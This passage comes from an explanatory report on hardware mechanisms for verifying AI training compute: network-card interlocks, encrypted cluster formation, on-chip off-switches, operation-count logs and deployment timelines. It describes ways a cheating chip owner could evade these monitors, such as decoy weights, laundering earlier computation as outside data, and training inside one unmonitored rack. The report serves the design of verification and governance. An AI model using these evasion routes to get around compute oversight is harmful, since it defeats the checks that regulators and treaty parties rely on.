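Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon's Nitro system as precedent for the NIC interlock. Nitro separates customers whose virtual machines share a cloud server. It moves security-sensitive operations off the server's main processors and onto a dedicated card, which forms a hardware boundary around the virtual machines. Petrie and Aarne report that other cloud companies use NICs in a similar way but publish less about it.

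Petrie and colleagues also reported in April 2025 that Amazon was working on custom NICs that would let it encrypt all traffic between its servers. Along with Amazon's plan to use its own cards in NVL72 racks, this is good evidence for part of the interlock proposal, namely that a large operator can put its own network hardware in front of Nvidia's GPUs and use it for security as well as networking.

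But Nitro protects customers on servers that Amazon runs, using cards that Amazon controls. An interlock might instead have to monitor Amazon itself, or a customer with full control of a data centre. It would need to produce records that a rival government could believe, and to withstand an owner with months of unsupervised access to the hardware. Nitro is not evidence that a network card can do either of these things, or that it can identify what an AI developer is computing.

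### How interlocks form a cluster

A single interlock has information only about its own traffic. To support a claim about a training run on thousands of chips, the interlocks have to identify one another and make sure nobody reads or changes their messages in transit. Petrie and Aarne call their procedure for doing this "encrypted cluster formation."

The interlocks use public-key encryption once, to exchange keys for symmetric encryption, which then protects the training data. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a device's public key, but only the device can decrypt it with its private key. This works between devices that have never shared a secret, but it is slow. Symmetric encryption uses the same key at both ends and is fast enough for training data.

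Suppose a cluster has three nodes, A, B and C, each with its own guarantee processor. A needs to send data to B and C, B to C, and C to A.

1. The operator declares a map of these connections, with a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the nodes to which it will send data. A lists B and C, B lists C, and C lists A.
3. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the nodes on its list. It can request them from an external authority, which must also approve the connections, or look them up in a table stored on the device.
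4. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key for AES-GCM, a symmetric method that also reveals alterations, and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
5. Each guarantee processor encrypts its session key with its recipients' public keys and sends it to them. A sends one encrypted copy of its key to B and another to C.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys. They can also check that the sender has approval to communicate with them.
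7. Each guarantee processor loads the keys it has received into the circuits that decrypt incoming data. B now has A's key, C has the keys of A and B, and A has C's key.

Training can then begin. When A has the same data for B and C, it encrypts the data once and sends the result to both.

The third step determines how much an outsider learns. If an external authority approves the connections, it receives the layout of the cluster before any work starts, and it can limit how much data the nodes exchange or for how long. It could also limit cluster size. For example, if only two nodes were allowed to work together, the authority could approve the connections between A and B and refuse those involving C, which would then have no key to decrypt the others' data. However, the developer would have to tell the authority about every cluster it formed and wait for a reply.

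A table on the device keeps the layout private and works without an outside connection. The device can use it to check that B's public key belongs to a genuine flexHEG device, but not that anyone has agreed to the cluster's size. This also requires trust in whoever compiled the table, since a false entry could let an unmonitored device join. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, as Nvidia does for offline attestation checks. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring flexHEG production publish its own table, so that anyone could compare the tables.

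Some network switches complicate this scheme because they perform calculations on the data passing through them. Nvidia's SHARP technology does this to reduce the amount of data the GPUs have to exchange. A switch cannot do these calculations on encrypted data without the key, so each such switch would need its own guarantee processor and would have to join the cluster as another node, decrypting the data, doing the calculation and encrypting the result.

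### One shared key per sender

Each sender uses a single key for all its recipients because in AI training one node often sends the same data to many others. If every pair had a separate key, A would have to encrypt the same data twice in the example, and hundreds of times if it had hundreds of recipients.

This saves work but makes a break-in more damaging. An attacker who opens B and extracts A's session key can read everything A sends, including data meant only for C. The attacker can also forge messages from A to C, because C checks A's messages with the same key. In a cluster where every node sends data to every other, one compromised node would expose every node's session key.

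Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its recent messages with its private key. B could not produce A's signature, so C would discover the forgery when A's next summary did not match the messages C had received. But C might already have used the false data by then, and the signatures would not stop the attacker from reading A's traffic. The summaries would also have to allow for packets lost by the network, or honest nodes would raise false alarms.

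### A single point of failure

Ansari objects that flexHEG puts all the monitoring in one guarantee processor. He compares this with a proposal to spread thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator, where an attacker who defeats one block still has to deal with the rest. He accepts that one processor inside an enclosure is easier to protect physically, but if it fails, nothing else does its job.

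An attacker who defeated that one processor could falsify the records of every accelerator behind it. Petrie and Aarne would make this harder by running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's answer. A back door in one processor would then not be enough to falsify a record. They admit that adding manufacturers could increase the risk of sabotage, since a single compromised processor might still be able to stop the chip. Monitors in other parts of the server could provide a further check, but they would add more hardware to audit.

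Accidental faults are a separate concern. Large training runs already stop often, and adding another part that can fail would increase the interruptions. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A NIC interlock has some advantage here because the server already depends on its NIC to take part in the run. Putting the monitor inside the card would not create a new place where traffic can stop, but it would give the card more ways to fail.

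The designers would also have to decide what happens to traffic when the monitor breaks. If the NIC keeps sending data, the training run continues but the record has a gap, and a cheating owner could cause such faults on purpose. If the NIC stops, the record stays complete but a minor fault can hold up thousands of GPUs. A system used only for verification could probably tolerate short, logged gaps, but one meant to enforce rules against a hostile owner would have to stop the traffic.

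Ansari also points out that no published work has addressed how passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing power the encryption would take, but that is only part of the overhead. The objection is strongest for an interlock beside the memory and weaker for one in the NIC, which handles far less data and often encrypts it already.

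### Cloud operators' own network hardware

The largest cloud companies have built their own systems for setting up clusters, managing networks and encrypting traffic. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that replacing these with a flexHEG version would probably be possible but costly. Treating the accelerator as a black box therefore reduces dependence on the chipmaker but creates dependence on the operator, which may be the company that a regulator wants to monitor.

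One compromise is to add the guarantee processor to the operator's own card as a small, separate block. Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source design that several manufacturers could include in their NICs. Amazon, for instance, could keep its networking hardware and software and give the block access to a buffer and the encryption keys. Outsiders would then have to confirm that Amazon had connected the block correctly and that no traffic went around it.

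Other researchers would copy the traffic without changing the operator's cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving accelerators. The taps could connect to individual chips or, more simply, to the links between servers. An inspector would later compare the samples with the code that the developer claimed to have run. This only works if the inspector can read the samples, which encryption between the accelerators may prevent.

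*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the monitor out to the data centre's connection to the outside world. Its proposed Secure Gateway Device would record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) and a timestamp for all traffic in and out. If a verifier later asked about some of that traffic, the developer would have to show that its declared workloads accounted for it. The operator could keep all its existing NICs, and the verifier would need to monitor far fewer links.

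However, the gateway, unlike the NIC interlock, does not monitor traffic between servers. The verifier has to infer what happened inside from what went in and out, and the developer has to be able to reproduce its declared work convincingly. Unlike encrypted cluster formation, the gateway also would not control which accelerators could work together. It suits a treaty that relies on later checks better than one that needs to stop a forbidden training run. Like the interlock, it is a schematic design.

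### Prototypes

The 2024 memo predicted that a concentrated research effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report described a proof of concept already being built from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The builders intended it to give other researchers something to improve, not to meet all the security requirements.

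No public account of a working interlock appears to exist as of October 2026, although a company or government may have built one privately. The flexHEG prototype that measures power use is not an interlock, and it is unclear whether it came from the same project. Ansari gives flexHEG verification the same low rating for readiness as on-chip metering.

This absence counts somewhat more against the interlock than against firmware, because outside researchers cannot load their own firmware onto Nvidia's GPUs but can buy a programmable network card and connect it to one. Petrie and Aarne recommend almost exactly this as a first experiment, leaving the security requirements until later. Such a prototype could show whether the card can follow a real training run closely enough to check a developer's claims about that run.

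## The case for custom silicon, and how long each option takes

Firmware has to run on processors that chipmakers designed for other jobs, and an interlock in a network card depends on other components to monitor data that stays inside the server. A monitor designed into the accelerator could avoid both limits. Petrie and Aarne expect this option to provide the best security and access to data but take the longest. The delay matters because AI companies are buying large numbers of chips in the meantime.

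### Why put the monitor on the chip

A monitor on the die, like firmware inside a GPU, would read signals that never leave the chip. To alter those signals, an attacker would probably need specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rebuild microscopic wires.

An on-die monitor is also harder to leave out than a separate part. The manufacturer prints it from the same mask (the stencil for a chip's circuits) as the accelerator, so every unit has one.

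Designers could also spread the controls across the die so that an attacker would have no single part to remove. For instance, tampering could trigger antifuses, tiny one-time switches throughout the chip that would permanently disable it.

However, a deeply integrated monitor is harder to transfer to another accelerator and harder for outsiders to check. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guarantee processor in its own block, so the manufacturer could publish that part of the design and keep the rest secret.

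*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises a commercial objection to using the same chip to run and verify the AI workload, because better security may mean delaying the whole chip or changing its supply chain. A company that competes on performance has little reason to accept this. A separate monitor can have its own schedule and suppliers.

### A guarantee processor on the die or in the memory

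The simplest custom silicon option is a single guarantee processor on the accelerator die. It could read the performance counters, the instructions arriving from the CPU and the contents of memory without sending any of this across a circuit board. Firmware on the GPU's management processors might have similar access, but it would be limited by those processors' speed and security. The new processor could include a reliable clock, protection against attacks on its power supply and enough computing power to recheck some of the accelerator's work. Its designers could start from open-source security processors, such as OpenTitan.

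A monitor could also run in the HBM, if manufacturers succeed in adding processors to it. They want to do this for efficiency, so that some calculations can finish without data leaving the memory, but a monitor could use the same processors. Every leading accelerator needs HBM, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only three companies that make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A monitor that all three adopted could therefore cover accelerators from many designers.

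It is unclear how much either location would improve on a network card. Petrie and Aarne list this as a question for future research, along with whether there is a way to be confident enough in what a network card reads from HBM over the server's internal links.

### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading controls much more widely through the chip. Each accelerator would contain thousands of "security blocks", each controlling a small but essential piece of the chip's logic. One block might direct data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. If it stopped working, data wouldn't reach the right place and the chip's results would be wrong.

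Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and does not perform its function.
2. It generates a 128-bit random number and sends this to whoever authorises the chip's use, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if the licence is valid, increases its allowance.
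5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops again.

This is close to Petrie's firmware design for offline licensing, but it fixes two of that design's weaknesses. The chip does not need secure memory to record used licences, because an old licence will not match a new random number. And an attacker who defeats one security check gains almost nothing, because they still have to disable most of the other blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The GPU's existing management processors could carry the requests and licences without needing to be trusted.

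Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, and that 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. He bases this mostly on a published circuit for checking signatures, and has not reported building a block or fitting thousands of them into a real accelerator.

Some blocks could use different methods, in case an attacker finds a flaw in the main method. In the simplest variant, which uses no cryptography, the authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block chooses at random. After 100 monthly licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one attempt per second, trying every combination would take about a year.

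The design also has practical problems. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kB of random numbers to renew its licences, which might worry the operator of a data centre with no outside connections. That figure fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks, but with 10,000 blocks the random numbers alone would come to 160 kB. Building the public key into the circuits stops an owner from replacing it, but also stops a regulator from doing so if the private key is stolen. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

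These blocks are mainly an off-switch. They can limit how many operations a chip performs but do not identify what it is computing. Petrie suggests that later versions might sign records of the computations they allowed, or permit only approved workloads, but he leaves both ideas to future work.

### The Barkhausen Institut's platform

Researchers at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden have gone further towards building one part of this. Their M3 platform puts a trusted component between an AI accelerator and the rest of the chip. *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma) describes the platform as a way to use accelerators from outside suppliers without trusting their internal design.

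M3 divides a chip into tiles. Each tile contains a processor, an accelerator or memory, plus a trusted communication unit that connects it to the chip's internal network. Tiles cannot communicate with each other unless a small operating system, which runs on its own tile, allows the connection. The communication units enforce this in hardware. The accelerator's tile also has a small RISC-V processor that translates between the accelerator and the rest of the system. In effect, M3's design is an on-die interlock that treats the accelerator as a black box.

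Pauls and colleagues laid out an 11-tile chip with an area of 10.28 mm² for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process. The communication unit took up 7.7% of the tile that held the AI accelerator. These figures come from the layout, and Pauls and colleagues report no tests of a manufactured chip.

The performance measurements come from a related system. Asmussen, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *TeeM3*, added protections that stop the operating system from changing a tile's connections or reading its memory while a protected program runs. They tested this on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for prototypes, with its processors running at 80 to 100 MHz:

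| Test | Slowdown from the added protections |
| --- | --- |
| Encrypting and hashing files with accelerators | Under 5% |
| Access to external memory | Under 1.5% |
| Access to fast on-chip memory | Up to 20% |

The accelerators in these tests encrypted and hashed data, and neither ran an AI model. Both the protected and unprotected versions sent their traffic through communication units, so the table shows only the overhead of the extra protections. It doesn't show the overhead of placing a communication unit in the accelerator's path, which an interlock's designers most need to know.

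The platform is also far from data-centre scale. The AI accelerator in the layout performs 32 billion 8-bit operations a second, while an H100 can perform about 60,000 times as many. The chip's internal network carries 16 bytes per clock cycle, so even at a billion cycles a second it would move 16 GB/s, compared with about 3 TB/s for an H100's memory. Much of TeeM3's communication unit is buffers, which would probably have to grow with the traffic. Asmussen and colleagues designed the platform for devices such as industrial robots, wearable medical devices and cars.

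Also, M3 protects a system's user from an untrustworthy component, whereas a flexHEG has to produce evidence that outsiders can believe even if the user is cheating. TeeM3 can attest to the software it is running, but it does not measure how much computation went into a model. It is good evidence that a small trusted unit can control an opaque accelerator's connections, but weak evidence about whether one could do so at an H100's speed.

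### How long integrated hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne split their estimate for integrated hardware into two stages. Adding a monitor to all the leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. After the new chips launched, older ones would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work in earnest. If they started at the end of 2026, the second stage would end between about September 2030 and late 2034.

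The length of the design stage is mostly a guess. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, although Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change takes about three years to reach customers. CNAS estimates 18 months to 4 years for development plus 4 years for the chips to spread, which gives a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years.

The second stage has better evidence, which Petrie and Aarne took from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, and that older generations tended to fall below half of the total about four years after they were introduced.

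Since then, turnover has been somewhat faster. Nvidia launched its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in late 2022, and production of the next generation, Blackwell, ramped up in early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. The think tank IFP estimated that by December 2025, installed Hoppers had just over half the total computing power of installed Blackwells, so Hopper had lost its majority about three years after launch.

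But a chip can remain useful as its share of the total shrinks. In the same month, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hoppers, including the top seven. IFP also found that earlier generations had been used to train frontier models for roughly four years. This supports the longer end of Petrie and Aarne's range more than the shorter end.

The estimate also depends on how fast AI computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025. According to its October 2026 figures, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the total also grows 2.5-fold a year, every new chip has a monitor from a certain date, and owners keep all their old chips. Unmonitored chips would then fall to a tenth of total computing power in about two and a half years. If the total grew 1.5-fold a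 year, it would take almost six years. Petrie and Aarne warn that growth may slow after 2030 because AI would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

Fast growth has a drawback as well as a benefit, because it also adds unmonitored chips before the monitored ones arrive. At 2.5-fold growth a year, owners would have more than 15 times as much unmonitored computing power after three years of design work as they had at the start.

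Even a small share of old chips left in use could break a fixed compute limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the total had already passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. One per cent of that is equivalent to 150,000 H100s, which at top speed could perform 10^26 low-precision operations in about four days. A real training run would take longer, but an agreement that relied on new silicon would still need a way to inspect, retrofit or retire old chips for years after the changeover.

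### Firmware and retrofits

For firmware or retrofitted parts, Petrie and Aarne estimate 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward. If it isn't, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the system into new products. The 2-to-4-year estimate is longer than Petrie's best case of one year for firmware licensing because it covers a much more ambitious system, with automated checks of what the accelerators compute.

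The estimates also end at different points:

| Option | Estimate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware licensing | Within 1 year, in the best case | Support on new and existing chips for an on/off control |
| FlexHEG by firmware or retrofit | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Development and deployment |
| FlexHEG built into accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Development, launch and displacement of older chips |

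The first accelerators with built-in monitors might appear about as soon as a retrofit, since the design stage alone takes 1 to 4 years. The retrofit's advantage is that it can also cover chips already in data centres.

Petrie and Aarne propose a $10 million to $100 million programme to develop the retrofit. The retrofit would combine a tamper-evident enclosure with a network-card interlock and software that records and checks the compute graph, the series of operations and data transfers that produce a result.

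| Project | Estimated work |
| --- | --- |
| Adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators | 2–10 person-years |
| Assess existing network cards | 2–4 person-years |
| Design an open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years |
| Create a language for describing workloads and a system for checking them | About 20 person-years |
| Build tools to translate existing accelerator code into that language | About 4 person-years |
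| Develop basic automated checks of the rules | 4 person-years |
| Explore more sophisticated checks | 10 person-years or more |

Together these projects would take 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the advanced checks prove difficult. A team of 25 could finish them in about two to four years if they ran in parallel. But some projects depend on the results of others, and the figures exclude the final work of combining everything and installing it in a data centre. Petrie and Aarne consider this integration the main uncertainty.

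Much of the programme would also help custom silicon, because manufacturers could later build the same guarantee processor and software into the accelerator.

### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development might continue on the same hardware well after that.

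The schedule was always tight. A well-funded project started as soon as the report was published in April 2025 would take two to four years, finishing between April 2027 and April 2029. Even on the most optimistic estimate, chips with built-in monitors could not have replaced older chips before about the end of 2028.

In April 2026, Ansari still placed flexHEG in the second-lowest of four readiness categories, and the interlock had no public prototype in late 2026. Large-scale deployment of the full system in 2027 therefore looks very unlikely. A simple firmware monitor could still reach large-scale deployment that year, but only if a chipmaker decided to ship one.

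### Whose consent each route needs

The routes also differ in who can refuse to cooperate:

| Route | Who would have to cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| Firmware inside the accelerator | The accelerator's designer, and owners who must install the update |
| Firmware or a new block in a network card | The card's maker and the data-centre operator |
| Replacement network card | The new card's maker and the data-centre operator |
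| Replacement management module | The data-centre operator, with less disruption because the accelerators' speed does not depend on it |
| Monitor in the HBM | The memory manufacturer, and probably the accelerator's designer |
| Monitor or off-switches on the die | The designer of every accelerator that the scheme covers |

A few companies could decide whether millions of chips get custom-silicon monitors. Nvidia alone would not be enough, because Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

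Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips. Its cooperation would therefore help a regulator count accelerators and inspect samples of finished chips. But TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs and could hardly add a monitor without their agreement.

Each data-centre operator would decide whether to retrofit, so regulators could begin with one willing operator but would have to persuade or compel each of the others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a project with little industry support should choose the least disruptive components, even though these offer weaker security and less capable monitoring.

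### Ansari's recommendation

Ansari's taxonomy compares 20 ways of governing AI hardware, including three designs for measuring computation on a chip. He favours the existing performance counters, which cost the least, for near-term domestic rules, and recommends guarantee processors inside protective enclosures for international agreements.

He is less keen on Petrie's embedded blocks as a basis for metering because they are exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single barrier around them. This judgement is based on published designs, since nobody has publicly attacked a working version of either one. It also does not rule out using both, and Petrie lists a secure enclosure among the defences for his blocks.

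Ansari's warning about timing applies to both. Hardware monitoring is feasible partly because few companies can make advanced chips, and he expects that concentration to weaken in roughly the time it takes to develop and deploy the monitors. If a government waited for a treaty before funding the work, manufacturers outside the agreement might be making some of the world's accelerators by the time the monitors were ready.

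## What each monitor can see and what could be faked

To certify a claim, a monitor needs relevant evidence that the owner could not have altered before it arrived. Checking a limit on total computation requires a count of operations and a record of which chips worked together. Checking a rule about training data requires the data itself, or at least a fingerprint of it. Firmware, a network card and a block on the accelerator die can each read some of this evidence directly, but they depend on other components for the rest.

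### Five kinds of evidence

Petrie and Aarne list five things that a guarantee processor could measure:

| Evidence | What it can show | Monitors that can read it at the source | What it crosses to reach other monitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM contents | The model's weights, structure and intermediate results | A monitor on the die or in the HBM, and probably firmware inside the GPU | The GPU's memory controller and the server's PCIe links |
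| Kernels | The operations that the CPU requested | A monitor on the die | The CPU's software, if the CPU has to declare what it sent |
| Network traffic | Which servers worked together and how much data they exchanged | A NIC interlock | The NIC, if a monitor elsewhere relies on the NIC's own records |
| Performance counters | Totals of operations, memory accesses and link use | Firmware inside the GPU or a monitor on the die | The GPU's firmware and usually a driver on the owner's CPU |
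| Power | How hard the chip is working, and in what rhythm | A sensor on the power cable | The GPU's firmware and driver, if the GPU reports its own power use |

Kernels show only the instructions the CPU sent, so they are useful only if the verifier trusts the accelerator to carry them out. The contents of memory show the result, whatever the instructions were. Power measurements are hard to falsify without physically changing the hardware, but they reveal nothing about the data.

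Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent sources, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. For example, an owner who hacked a GPU to report half its operations would also need to explain why it used so much electricity.

### Testing the "only path" claim

Petrie and Aarne describe their interlock as "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator". This could be true of a block on the die, or of chiplets that together cover every link. It isn't true of the NIC version. Several kinds of data bypass the NIC or reach it in a form that it cannot trust:

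| Gap | What could close it |
| --- | --- |
| NVLink traffic between the 72 GPUs of a rack | An enclosure around the whole rack, or guarantee processors in the NVLink switches |
| Kernels sent by the CPU | Declarations from the CPU or GPU that the guarantee processor checks, or a monitor on the die |
| Data from storage and the internet | A second interlock on the front-end network |
| False answers when the NIC reads HBM | Comparison with network traffic, or a monitor in the HBM or on the die |
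| Confidential computing that blocks those reads | A change by Nvidia to admit approved cards |

Enclosing the rack would let a verifier treat it as one very large accelerator with the NICs at its boundary, although the NICs still could not observe the NVLink traffic inside. That may be enough for a rule about total computation. Seventy-two GPUs running at an H100's top speed for 100 days would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the 10^26 threshold. Even if the chips were ten times as fast, the rack would reach only an eighth of the threshold. A developer who wanted to pass it quickly would have to connect several racks, and the NICs would record the traffic between them.

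The same blind spot is much more serious for a rule about what a model learns, because someone could adapt an existing model to a dangerous purpose entirely inside one rack. Adapting a model can take far less computation than training it.

Monitors in the NVLink switches would cover this traffic, but they would have more data to handle than monitors on the network. On Rubin, NVLink can carry several times as much data per GPU as the network can. The switches would probably also need decryption keys, because Vera Rubin can encrypt its NVLink traffic.

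A NIC can try to look inside the rack by reading the GPUs' memory through DMA, but those reads pass through components that the owner might have altered. An owner training a forbidden model could keep a permitted one in memory as a decoy, and an altered component could return the decoy's weights for every read. If the training spans several racks, the decoy also has to be consistent with the weight updates that leave through the NIC, which the interlock reads directly. Training inside one rack produces no such traffic to check the decoy against. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify a full record when the network readings are accurate and the memory readings are not.

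Encryption can also limit what a monitor learns from the traffic. If the accelerators encrypt data before it reaches the NIC, an interlock without their keys can record only the data's size and destination. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that developers could disclose some keys to the verifier's chips under supervision. Alternatively, they could leave confidential computing off during normal operation and test it occasionally on a small fraction of the hardware. The second option would reduce the protection that developers want for their weights.

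The same report proposes a test that does not rely on DMA. A monitor that can send data into the cluster could fill most of the cluster's memory with random data, leaving little room for a hidden model, then check that the cluster can return the data. At 100 GB/s, filling the 80 GB of memory on one H100 would take 0.8 seconds. But the owner could move the hidden model into the CPU's memory or onto a disk during the test, so the monitor would have to fill or disconnect those too. The test would also interrupt legitimate work.

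A monitor further from the chip sees less of the chip's communication. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats distant network taps mainly as a supplement to rerunning parts of the workload. Taps on every link between chips could provide an independent guarantee, but some of those links are inside proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign.

### Counting operations across a cluster

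Even a perfect operation counter on one chip cannot give the total for a model trained on thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that every interlock keep a log of all the computation that could have contributed to the data it holds, and pass that log on with the data.

They assume that each interlock has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed, whether from performance counters, the kernels or power use. If a verifier trusts none of these, it can calculate an upper limit by multiplying the chip's top speed by the time it has been running.

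Attaching a single running total of operations to each message would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B with the total 2,000. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with the total 3,000. A adds this to its own 2,000 and reports 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for each accelerator:

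1. The operator switches each accelerator off long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. Its interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front of it.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

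With three accelerators, the logs might develop like this:

| Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | A 2,000 | A 2,000 | Empty |
| B performs 1,000 and sends the result to A and C | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to C | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,500, B 1,000 |
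| C performs 400 | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,500, B 1,000, C 400 |

C's log adds up to the correct total, 3,900. With single running totals, C would have reported 8,900. B's log leaves out A's last 500 operations, which is fine because they could not have affected anything B holds.

When data leaves the cluster, the interlock can sign a certificate that includes the full log. Someone who combines two certified results can then find any shared sources and avoid counting them twice.

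The method still has a small gap. An accelerator might generate many attempts at a piece of training data and send only the successful ones. If it sends nothing, the work behind its failed attempts might not appear in any other log, even though the developer benefited from ruling them out.

### The size of the log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to distinguish accelerators from outside data. An 8-byte count would be too small, because an H100 at top speed would overflow it in under three hours. Entries for a million sources therefore take up about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. A network card that handles 100 GB/s would take 0.3 milliseconds to send that much data.

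They consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. For one large transfer they are right, since a gigabyte takes 10 milliseconds to send and the log adds only 3%. For small messages the overhead could be severe:

| Data in the message | Time to send the data | Time to send data and log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GB | 10 ms | 10.3 ms |
| 100 MB | 1 ms | 1.3 ms |
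| 1 MB | 0.01 ms | 0.31 ms |

A card that sent 1,000 small messages a second would spend 30% of its capacity on logs. At about 3,300 messages a second, the logs alone would fill the link. Petrie and Aarne give no message sizes for real training runs, so it is unclear how often this would happen. They suggest that intermediate nodes could shorten the log by summarising the counts for groups of accelerators. The problem would be much smaller in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, where the log would be 0.3 MB.

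Another remedy might come from Petrie and Aarne's solution to a different problem. An accelerator may keep calculating while it sends a long result, so the count logged at the start of the transfer could be too low by the end. They would add a margin to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeded it. The interlock would also hold back incoming data until the transfer finished. The margins do not accumulate, because each receiver keeps the highest count for a source rather than adding successive counts together.

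Interlocks could perhaps send the full log less often, for example once a second, if they used larger margins. If every count in a million-chip log included a margin for one more second at an H100's top speed, the total error would be 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.002% of the 10^26 threshold. This would need careful design, because data from a new source still couldn't travel further without an updated log.

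### Earlier computation hidden in outside data

Switching the accelerators off resets their counts. A developer could try to exploit this by training up to the limit, saving the weights outside the cluster, restarting with a new log that begins at zero, and loading the weights as "training data". Several clusters could also exchange results during training and describe them as outside data.

Petrie and Aarne propose recording the hash and size of all incoming data. A verifier could then accept the data on one of two grounds.

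One is an explanation from an auditor, who inspects the data, perhaps by tracing the origins of a random sample, and signs its hash to confirm that people produced it. The interlock's record later shows whether the developer used the same data.

The other is age. An auditor or a public blockchain confirms that the hash existed a certain time ago. Suppose a rule stops every run at 10^26 operations and accepts outside data only after three months. A developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27, with nine waits between them, which would take at least 27 months even if training took no time. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) A delay of a few seconds might be enough to prevent clusters from working in parallel, because training requires them to exchange data so frequently. The interlock could impose this delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data.

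Neither method suits a service that answers users' questions, because nobody can audit those questions in advance or delay them for months. Petrie and Aarne would therefore let small amounts of unexplained data through and log the total. With an allowance of 1 GB a day, smuggling in a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 1,000 days. But the same allowance would let through a small set of changes to a model, or several hundred million words of text written by a more capable model.

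Text written by AI models also makes the auditor's job harder. Developers now train on a lot of it, so a rule that accepted only human writing would exclude much legitimate work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a developer could supply the program that generated the data. The verifier would then have to count the computation behind that program toward the model's total.

### Declaring the compute graph

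An operation count cannot show what the operations achieved, so Petrie and Aarne would have the developer declare its workload's compute graph. Software on the guarantee processors would then use the graph to determine, for example, whether a model was being trained or only used to answer questions.

Petrie and Aarne recommend that a developer declare each operation as it happens, rather than the whole graph before starting. Declaring the graph in advance works for a fixed sequence of operations, but many current models use a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through different parts of the network depending on its content. Nobody can list those operations beforehand. Logging completed operations also avoids a theoretical problem, since no general method can predict from a program's code everything that it will do.

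By one rough estimate, an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and each takes 1 KB to describe, which gives 10 KB of log a second. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB a second, and a million would produce 10 GB, too fast for a single solid-state drive to record. The guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves and exchange summaries.

Ten kernels a second seems far too low. Developers of the largest models do not publish their launch rates, but a smaller experiment allows a rough check. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on one H200 GPU. Processing two batches of text and updating the weights took 1.24 seconds. Such a model has about 40 layers, each with at least four large matrix multiplications, and training roughly triples the number because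 the calculation also runs backwards. That makes about 480 multiplications per batch, or 960 in 1.24 seconds, which is about 770 a second without counting smaller kernels.

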